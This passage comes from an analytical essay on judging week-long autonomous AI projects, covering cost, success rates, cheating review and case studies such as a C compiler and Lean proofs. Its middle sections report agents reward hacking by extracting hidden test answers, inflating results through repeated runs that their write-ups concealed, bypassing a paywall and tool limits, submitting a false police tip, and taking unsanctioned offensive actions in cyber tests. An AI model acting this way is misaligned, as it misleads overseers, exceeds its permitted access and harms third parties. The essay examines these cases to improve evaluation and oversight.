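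Speed is a separate advantage. An agent that delivers the stock system overnight may be worth more to the owner than a cheaper freelancer who takes two weeks, especially just before Christmas. But failed attempts take time as well as money. If each run takes a day and each inspection takes two, an agent with a 40% success rate will need 7.5 days on average to produce a sound system. The owner could start five runs at once and have a 92% chance of at least one success in three days, if the attempts are independent and all five can be inspected in the same two days. That would cost $1,500 in runs and inspections, twice the $750 average for trying one at a time.

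Agents also can't do much to speed up projects that are mostly waiting. About 90% of the ten-week neural network project went on training and on queuing for computers, so even an instantaneous agent would have saved only one week. Evaluators should report delivery time alongside cost without converting it into dollars, because the cost of a day's delay varies widely between clients.

### Success at a stated budget

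A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the agent's budget. METR's note quotes the UK AI Security Institute, which found that agents succeeded so often on one set of tasks without a 2.5 million token limit that the institute could no longer calculate time horizons. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting results by cost so that readers can judge whether spending more would lead to more progress.

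Suppose an evaluator tests the same agent with three spending limits, and each run uses its full allowance. Checking still costs $100 and set-up $50 per project:

| Limit per run | Success rate | Cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | $1,550 |
| $200 | 40% | $800 |
| $1,000 | 50% | $2,250 |

A company that wanted to impress clients could truthfully advertise the 50% success rate and the $200 price, although they come from different runs. Together they imply a cost of $650 per accepted project, which the agent does not achieve at any of the three limits. Reporting the rate and the price from the same runs, as in "40% of projects accepted at $200 per run", prevents this.

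The evaluator should also tell the agent its spending limit before it starts, since a sensible worker plans a $50 job differently from a $1,000 one. Some scaffolds spend little on easy projects and more on hard ones, so the registration should specify whether $200 is the maximum for each run or the average across runs.

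## Checking how the agent reached its result

An agent can stay within its budget and satisfy the client without having done all the work. Suppose the owner of the bicycle-parts business receives a tidy stock list, with a note from the agent claiming that it checked every merged duplicate. The owner would see much the same screen even if the agent had cheated or the note were false. The agent may have checked the first few hundred lines and invented the rest, or copied the scanner code from another firm's product. If the evaluator also uses automatic tests, the agent may have written the expected answers into the program, which is a form of reward hacking. Or the agent may have produced sound work but never checked the merges as it claimed.

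An agent working unwatched for a week has many chances to take such a shortcut. If it had a 1% chance of taking one in each hour of work, 33% of 40-hour projects would contain at least one, compared with 1% of one-hour tasks. The real rate probably rises when an agent gets stuck, and agents are more likely to get stuck on a long project. In their survey of open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues found that reward hacking was common when agents ran with full autonomy.

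### How METR reviews suspicious runs

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR looks for it once the runs are complete:

1. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand.
2. Several people examine the flagged runs.
3. The reviewers settle any changes to the scores, and METR calculates the time horizon from the corrected results.

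The standard correction is to count a run as a failure if the agent cheated. An evaluation has about 1,000 runs, and the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Cheating that nobody flags is counted as success. Suppose 100 runs include 20 honest successes and 30 that passed by cheating. If the review catches 90% of the cheating, three false successes remain and the success rate appears to be 23%. If it catches only 60%, the rate appears to be 32%, and more than a third of the successes are false.

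In June 2026, the treatment of cheating changed a headline figure by a factor of about 24. METR (2026) was evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. It calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs that cheated | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
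| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first figure is about a day and a half of human work and the last is nearly seven weeks. The same runs could therefore be used to conclude either that Sol can do a week's work or that it can't.

On one task, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Such runs provide no evidence that an agent can write the program itself, so counting them as successes is wrong. Excluding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as failures may be a little harsh, since the agent might have found an honest solution if it had kept trying.

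METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. In a demonstration with a client, the result should still count as a failure, because the client did not get the work. The evaluator can close the gap and test the agent again, as long as the first result stays in the record.

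Even a little undetected cheating can matter when scores are close. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol scored 88.8 on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, against 88.0 for GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation that Sol sometimes cheats. False successes on one task in a hundred would be enough to produce that lead.

### Epoch AI's test of original research

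Cheating is harder to define in research projects, because there is often no rule to break. Epoch AI ran into this problem with InnovationEval, a test of whether agents can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Epoch AI chose GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. It gave each 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, blocked their internet access, and asked for a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

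On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO produced. But Sol's method made training much slower, and some of its gain came from outside the scope of the task. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded the out-of-scope gain, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents had reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by chance. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average even if nothing has improved. In their logs, both models acknowledged that the repeats would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned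 the repeats only briefly and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, even though the mechanisms did little, while barely acknowledging the existing methods behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. Still, a company that read only the write-ups could have adopted a slower training method for very little benefit. Epoch AI avoided this mistake because its researchers checked the work, but having to check it reduces the value of delegating research to an agent.

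Owen and Bye do not claim to know whether the agents intended to cheat, were confused or were behaving incoherently. The evaluator doesn't need to know which, because the inflated part of the score must be removed regardless. The test covered only one human invention, so the scores are weak evidence of how agents would do in research generally. The misleading write-ups are the more worrying result, since both models produced them.

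Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but did not mention SDPO or say its method came from existing work. Epoch AI believes that Astra mostly remembered the technique, but someone who compared only the scores would have concluded that it was better at inventing techniques.

### Finishing a project by working around a restriction

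An agent may also do the work itself but break someone else's rules in the process. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

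Anthropic was using Claude on an internal statistics project that needed public data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), which relays reports by Axios and the Guardian, Claude obtained aggregate vote counts from a Georgia state website without paying the usual fee. Nobody had asked it to do so. Anthropic said that Claude did not change any voting records or retrieve individual voters' records.

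The vote counts would be the same whether or not somebody had paid for them. A client could check every number in a chart based on them and find nothing wrong.

In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. This was false information that completed a form, like the telephone number an agent invented for Apple, but it could have done more harm because detectives might have acted on it.

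These cases show that such things happen but not how often. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of runs it had reviewed. A rate is available for one unusual test, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the test involved attacking computers, this rate is a poor guide to how an agent would behave while building a stock system.

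### Whether such a run should count

There is a reasonable argument that the Georgia case should count if the only question is ability. Claude found the right data but avoided paying a small fee for it, and paying a fee takes little skill. With a budget for data, it could presumably have done the same project properly. The case in which Sol extracted the expected answer is different because Sol avoided the difficult part of its task.

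The claim under test is that the agent delivers work a client can accept, and a client who knew about the unpaid fee would have good reason to refuse the work. If the agent had taken a supplier's price list without paying for it, the bicycle-parts owner could face a bill or a lawsuit. A freelancer's work would be unacceptable for the same reason, so the rule does not hold agents to a higher standard than people.

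The evaluator should therefore count the run as a failure in the success rate, but describe it in the published report as evidence that the agent may have the ability. A later run with the fee paid could confirm this. People who want early warning of new abilities would still get it, and people who want to hire an agent would not mistake the run for a usable result.

An agent also needs an acceptable way to deal with the restriction. Under the rules on human help, it may ask the client whether to spend $40 on the data, and a person may pay if the agent cannot. Evaluators should not fail an agent for stopping at a barrier that would also have stopped an honest worker.

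Some breaches are harder to judge. Using a link shortener to get around a limit in a browsing tool may harm nobody, and the limit may have been a technical accident. The registered rules should specify which breaches void a run, because otherwise the evaluator has to decide after seeing whether the project succeeded. A run should not count as valid just because the agent stayed focused on its assignment. In an earlier set of incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that its models gained access to other organisations' systems while still trying to solve the exercises they had been given.

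Monitoring can limit the damage in the meantime. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This fits the rule that people watching a demonstration may stop a run but not steer it.

### What outsiders need in order to check

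Outsiders first need the exact brief and standing instructions, because otherwise they can't tell whether an agent used a forbidden strategy. METR also believes the wording of a task and the prompts in the scaffold can change how often a model cheats.

Reviewers also need the full logs of every run, including the failures. In the UK test, 34 of the 43 runs contained no unsanctioned action, so a company could have published only those logs and left out the other nine. Even a random sample of five logs would have had a 29% chance of missing all nine.

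Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between repeating a run and checking its analysis. Even with published logs, other researchers can't repeat a long run on live websites, because the websites change. But they can use the logs to check the experimenters' claims about it and look for things the experimenters missed.

Someone who does not work for the developer should judge the logs. Rijo observes that Anthropic wrote the October report, did the investigation and made the product. The arrangement was better for the UK incident, because the institute published its own report alongside Anthropic's.

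An outside evaluator may still not be fully independent. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the published account. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An agreement for a week-long demonstration should give the evaluator the right to publish its verdict, whatever it is.

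### The limits of reading logs

Kapoor and colleagues point out that the logs of a long project can contain hundreds of millions of tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 10,000 hours to read 200 million tokens, or about five years of full-time work. Evaluators therefore have to use AI to search the logs, and the search can miss things.

Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity tests is a good example. After its models gained access to real systems during the tests, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic later noticed, while assembling files for METR, that its search had missed a set of transcripts, and these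 contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider search, in which a first scan narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The wider search is reassuring about severe incidents but less so about small ones. It used a Claude model to review other Claude models, so an outside check would be more useful than another internal scan. Having to prepare files for an outsider had already revealed the first gap.

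For a single project, checking backwards from the delivered work takes less work than reading everything. An expert could pick 100 lines of the new stock list at random and trace each to the original spreadsheet. If the agent had invented 3% of the lines, the expert would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The expert could also take each statement in the agent's final note, such as "I tested what happens when both shops sell the same part", and look for that test in the log. Tracing each reported score back to the runs that produced it would have exposed the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's experiment.

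Confidentiality also makes checking harder. The logs of the stock project would contain the owner's prices and suppliers, and a developer may want to protect its scaffold or the model's raw reasoning. Redaction is often justified, but readers can't tell whether the missing parts matter. When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the public got a redacted report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws conclusions from that report, although Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the full version.

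Anthropic planned to show the redacted text from its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview to an internal team and some external reviewers, and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. In a demonstration, the independent judge could likewise read everything and state publicly whether the hidden parts affect the verdict.

### Agents that know they are being tested

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and METR observed a good deal of this in Sol. This awareness matters less for a test of ability than one might expect, because an agent that builds a working stock system has shown that it can build one, whether or not it knew it was being evaluated. Kapoor and colleagues gave this reason for telling their agent about the evaluation. They also thought concealment was becoming impractical, partly because future agents may read published descriptions of earlier experiments.

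A high score is good evidence that an agent can do the project only if the agent earned it by doing the work. An agent that detects it is being tested may look for the scoring rule instead. It may also perform below its ability, in which case the test would understate what it can do.

Awareness of being tested is a much bigger problem for a test of conduct, because an agent that pays every fee while under evaluation might not do so for an ordinary client. Believing that a situation is artificial could also make conduct worse. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Claude had read in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later changed one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and reports that Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions. The mistaken belief therefore can't be the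 whole explanation.

In an announced test, the delivered system is therefore stronger evidence of the agent's ability than a clean log is of its honest conduct. Logs from ordinary paid projects, reviewed with the clients' consent, would be better evidence of honest conduct. Rijo reports that Anthropic is now scanning its own internal use of Claude. If the company publishes the number of runs it reviewed along with the incidents it finds, outsiders could compare conduct in ordinary work with conduct in tests.

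## Published demonstrations measured against the criteria

None of the best-known demonstrations of long autonomous work meets all seven criteria. In 2026, agents built a web browser, wrote a C compiler, rebuilt existing programs without seeing their source code, and turned two famous mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Each project would take a person much longer than a week. The projects differ in how much people helped and in how anyone could judge the finished work.

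### Cursor's web browser

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced the browser in January in a post on X that drew over six million views. He wrote that it "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. Goldman (2026) remarks in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that a half-working browser would not have got people talking if human engineers had built it.

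Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a piece also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, planner agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Cursor reports hundreds of workers running at once, while Willison's interview with the engineer behind the browser, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), puts the number of parallel agents in the thousands.

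Before the run, people chose the project and designed this division of labour, which Cursor says solved most of its problems in coordinating agents. Designing the scaffold, which includes the judge agent, was preparation rather than help with the browser, because Cursor can use the same scaffold for other projects. The claim that nobody intervened during the week is harder to assess, because it comes from the head of the company and an outsider would need the full logs to confirm it.

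The browser fails on acceptance. Kapoor and colleagues judged it far from production quality, and Truell described it modestly. Willison (2026) tried it and was impressed enough to revise a forecast, predicting on 27 January that a small team using AI assistance would build a production-grade browser by 2029. Even Willison therefore thought that a browser people could rely on might be up to three years away, and expected people to help build it.

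A less famous experiment in Cursor's post is closer to a test with a client, since Cursor itself would have to use the result. Agents spent more than three weeks converting part of Cursor's own product from one programming library, Solid, to another, React, with about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The new code was passing the company's automatic checks, but Cursor wrote that it still needed careful review.

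Willison mentions trillions of tokens in his summary but gives no price. Even at a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, one trillion would cost $1 million, enough to pay a skilled engineer for more than three years at METR's rate of $150 an hour. The cost of such work has since fallen. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared Cursor's old and new systems by having both build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. The new system, with better coordination, achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost, so some of January's expense was probably due to an immature scaffold.

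### The C compiler

The compiler project had a much clearer goal. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes asking 16 agents to write a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, and the resulting compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families. They ran for two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026).

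The task required the compiler to build the Linux kernel, which gave Carlini a demanding and objective test. A compiler that mishandles common features of C will fail on a program that large. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) reports that the compiler could also build many other open-source projects.

InfoQ hedges about human help, as its title suggests. Ars Technica describes the supervision as minimal and warns of "key caveats". Carlini writes that the agents work "without active human intervention" and presents the method as a new way of supervising language models. The word "active" leaves room for indirect help. A researcher can change what the agents do next without messaging them, by changing the tests or the standing instructions between sessions. There were many opportunities for this in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks,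 so a record of human help should include every change to the tests, the instructions and the scaffold.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the Swift language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). He thinks that AI is automating implementation, which makes the design and long-term maintenance of software more important, and that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming natural work for AI. A C compiler fits this description well, because programmers have been writing C compilers for about fifty years and textbooks explain how to organise one. The agents had a great deal of difficult work to do, but other people had already decided what a C compiler is for and how it should behave.

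It is also hard to be sure how much of the work was new, because open-source C compilers were almost certainly in the model's training data, as open-source browsers were for Cursor's agents. Still, writing 100,000 lines that work together requires much more than remembering fragments of existing code.

The $20,000 would pay an $80-an-hour developer for 250 hours, or just over six weeks. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for gotree, the bioinformatics toolkit in MirrorCode, a person would take between 12 and 106 weeks to write 100,000 lines, so the agents were probably much cheaper. The comparison leaves out Carlini's own time and the cost of an expert review. It is also somewhat artificial, because excellent C compilers are free and few clients would pay for another.

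### MirrorCode

Unlike Cursor's browser and the compiler, MirrorCode had an outside evaluator in charge of the run. Epoch AI developed the benchmark with METR, which also funded it, and published preliminary results in April 2026. The full version, released in June, has 25 programs for agents to rebuild. People chose the programs and prepared the tests beforehand, but Mantell and Stewart state that no human is in the loop once the agents start.

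To pass, an agent's program had to produce exactly the same output as the original. The agents had no internet access, and Epoch AI kept some of the tests hidden so that an agent could not pass by storing a table of expected outputs.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score in the full release, 56%, equivalent to 14 of the 25 programs. The Decoder reports that every model failed on the most complex programs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

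The benchmark also gives agents a large enough budget to make a serious attempt. According to The Decoder, comparable tests often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, even when a person would need weeks. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the agent programmed for 19 days. At that run's average rate of spending, a $10 limit would have ended it within two hours.

The human times are the least certain part of the results. Epoch AI's estimate for gotree is a judgment, and it ranges from 2 to 17 weeks. Even for the very simple calendar utility, programmers discussing the benchmark online argued over whether an average computer science student could rebuild it in three days and match its output in all 1,365 test cases.

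A rough calculation still supports the claim that gotree is more than a week's work. To write 16,000 lines in one 40-hour week, an engineer would have to produce 400 lines an hour, including the time spent working out what the original program does. The rate would be 200 lines an hour over two weeks and about 24 over 17 weeks. A rebuilt program might be shorter than the original, but probably not by enough to make the one-week pace realistic.

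Apart from possible contamination, the results are limited because people rarely want an exact copy of a program. The original program fully defines what the copy should do, whereas the bicycle-parts owner's brief leaves much undecided. MirrorCode is therefore good evidence that agents can do long, closely specified software projects alone, but weak evidence about open-ended ones.

### What a proof checker settles

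In mathematics, a computer can check whether finished work is correct without a client's judgment. The author, human or AI, writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A core program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms, and it rejects the proof if a step is wrong or missing. This means people can confirm that the proof is valid without trusting the author or understanding the whole argument.

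A reader has to check what the author proved, because a slip in a definition can produce a valid proof of a different theorem. Lean also lets authors add their own axioms and use a placeholder, called "sorry", for a missing proof, so someone has to confirm that the final theorem depends on neither. Lean's kernel can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let Lean accept a bogus few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the next version includes a fix.

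Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses how much weight Lean checks deserve, using the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Xena argues that the code carries important information, but that AI-written code has to pass certain tests first, and in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically. Xena disagrees both with readers who treat the code as a guarantee and with those who dismiss it because Lean has had bugs and AI models reward hack.

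Translating a known proof into Lean, which mathematicians call formalising it, takes a very long time. Every step must be written out, including obvious ones that a human reader could fill in, and only a small fraction of existing mathematics is available in Lean to build on. The task is also closely specified, because the goal is fixed in advance and the published proof supplies the route. An agent still has to choose definitions and divide up the argument, but Lean's checker tests each step, so the agent can always tell whether it has succeeded.

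### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked version. Dozens of Claude agents, running on a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, wrote it between 7 and 17 August. It has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

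Anthropic describes the agents as working "largely autonomously", and the details support this. According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities and offered encouragement. Anthropic quotes two comments by the researcher Tianyi Peng, who said that a particular construction "sounds high priority" and asked the agents to finish a theorem by Barry Mazur soon. The timeline also mentions a human reviewer's remark about which of Mazur's arguments the proof followed, but Claude was considering it about five hours after that part of the proof was complete.

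Telling an agent what to do next is redirection, so the run does not count as unsupervised under the rules set out earlier. Comments this brief can hardly have supplied much of the mathematics, but they may have helped with planning. The agents had failed at planning in earlier attempts, when they lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded only after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had built. It keeps a map of which statements depend on which others, so an agent can see what still needs proving. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory, credits the platform with making the proof possible.

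The 11-day count starts with the Prove2Me run and excludes the failed attempts, although work from those attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. The agents also relied on earlier human work. They followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files, with credit, from two existing Lean projects.

The checking was unusually thorough. Prove2Me had checked each statement separately, so Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built the whole proof as one project. That build fails if the theorem depends on a placeholder or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An outside tool confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement. A second kernel, written independently in another programming language, also accepted every declaration. This guards against the kind of bug that Trail of Bits found,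 because a false proof would have to pass both programs' checks.

The published excerpts also contain examples of honest reporting. Soon after the platform marked the theorem as proved, a member of the team asked excitedly whether the whole thing was now formalised. Claude replied that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Earlier that day, one agent had admitted approving a false statement that another agent caught by working through an example. Claude mostly chose the excerpts itself, so they are not a random sample of its conduct.

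Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, reviewed the proof and called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". He also thought such proofs were now robust enough to build on. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that the result adds nothing to our knowledge of mathematics itself, as opposed to formalisation.

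The proof would fail most of the mechanical entry rules for Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, according to Claude's own assessment. Anthropic published it without comments. About two in five of the theorem statements in its proof files are word-for-word copies of statements in other files, and over 300 files declare the same basic lemma. After an upgrade to Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. Many of the famous theorems in the proof are restricted versions, sufficient for Fermat's Last Theorem but not for general use.

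These are real faults in a library, but the task was to prove one theorem, and the agents proved it.

The run used about six billion output tokens, which The Next Web estimates would cost roughly $300,000 at list prices, excluding staff time and the failed attempts. Buzzard's five-year, £1 million grant pays for a different job, which is to build a readable library that other people can extend.

In November, Anthropic repeated the proof without a researcher steering the agents. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents finished it in 28.7 hours, with a third as many output tokens as the earlier run and a proof one seventh as long. They used ordinary tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me. One agent led the other 999, and the scaffold sent it 19 automatic reminders of the time left, which don't count as human help.

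But the November brief gave the agents much more help than the August one. It listed 60 statements to prove, which were the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it. It included a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the earlier agents had proved. The August agents had written the intermediate statements themselves, but they had a researcher to comment on priorities, which the November agents did not. An agent team that started from the one-line theorem and received no comments would be a stronger demonstration than either.

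The November agents had no internet access, so they could not copy the September proof from the web, but they could have reproduced parts of it if it was in their model's training data. Martin calls the run a "toy experiment", which understates its scale but fairly reflects how little it can establish about unsupervised work.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced on 26 October the first full computer-checked proof that mathematicians have a complete list of the finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The computer-checked version took 24 days to produce and has about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

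Some press coverage gave the AI nearly all the credit. 新智元 writes that the AI itself proved new mathematics to repair a gap in the human proof. Axiom's own description is more balanced, stating that its engineers and mathematicians "directed swarms of dozens of AI agents". 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) likewise says human mathematicians and engineers organised the agents.

On the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people, eight of them for mathematics. The site doesn't give their hours, but if each had spent only one eight-hour day on the project, the human work would total 248 hours, or more than six working weeks. The agents also started from a blueprint with 108 milestones, based on 139 papers and books. According to 新智元, the system divided the milestones into about 380 smaller tasks.

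The finished project has 100 milestones and draws on 715 papers and books, so the plan changed considerably along the way. An evaluator would want to know whether the agents or the staff found the extra sources and reorganised the milestones, because this was a large part of the planning and would count as human help if the staff did it.

The most interesting human help came where the published mathematics was wrong. Most of the errors Axiom found were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 were serious enough to need resolving. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. 新智元 traces the problem to a claim in a 1986 paper, for which there is a counterexample.

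The agents had a published argument to translate until they found the error, and then somebody had to find another route. 新智元 reports that Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and that the repair was a new theorem based on Solomon's 1976 work. Finding the error was a remarkable achievement for the AI system, and the agents may also have done much of the work on the repair. But specialists joined in when the project became more open-ended, so the repair is weak evidence that the agents could have closed the gap alone.

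Lean checked every logical step, so the proof meets the acceptance criterion. The theorem's statement takes more effort to read than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line. Besides the cyclic and alternating groups, the classification includes 16 infinite families and 26 sporadic groups, and Lean needs a precise definition of each. A group theorist who wants to rely on the result should read those definitions first.

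新智元 calls the result the largest open-source software project in history by lines of code. Line count is a poor measure of how much the agents achieved, since Anthropic's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was one seventh as long as its first. Some of the people who know Lean best also worry about very long, machine-written proofs. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that a rushed and careless effort would probably do lasting damage. They wrote this ten days before Axiom's announcement, in response to calls to formalise everything as fast as possible.

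### The five cases side by side

In the table, "partly met" includes developers' claims that outsiders don't have enough evidence to confirm. The Fermat column refers to the August run. The two proofs partly meet the condition that the task be chosen in advance, because a company cannot alter a famous theorem after failing to prove it, but each company chose its own theorem and announced it after succeeding.

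| Criterion | Cursor's browser | C compiler | MirrorCode | Fermat proof | Classification proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Advance choice | Not reported | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| No human help | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Acceptance | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Met |
| Repeated success | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
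| Cost | Not reported | Partly met | Met for gotree | Partly met | Not reported |
| Honest route | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Met |

All five projects contain far more than a week of work, so length is no longer the main obstacle. Acceptance is strongest where a machine can check the result and weakest for the browser, which people have to judge by using it. The two proofs do worst on human help, partly because Anthropic and Axiom disclosed more about it than Cursor did, which should not count in Cursor's favor. All five projects also recreated something that already existed, whether a type of program, a particular program or a proof. No agent in these projects started from an ordinary client's short brief, decided what the client needed, and delivered work that the client accepted.
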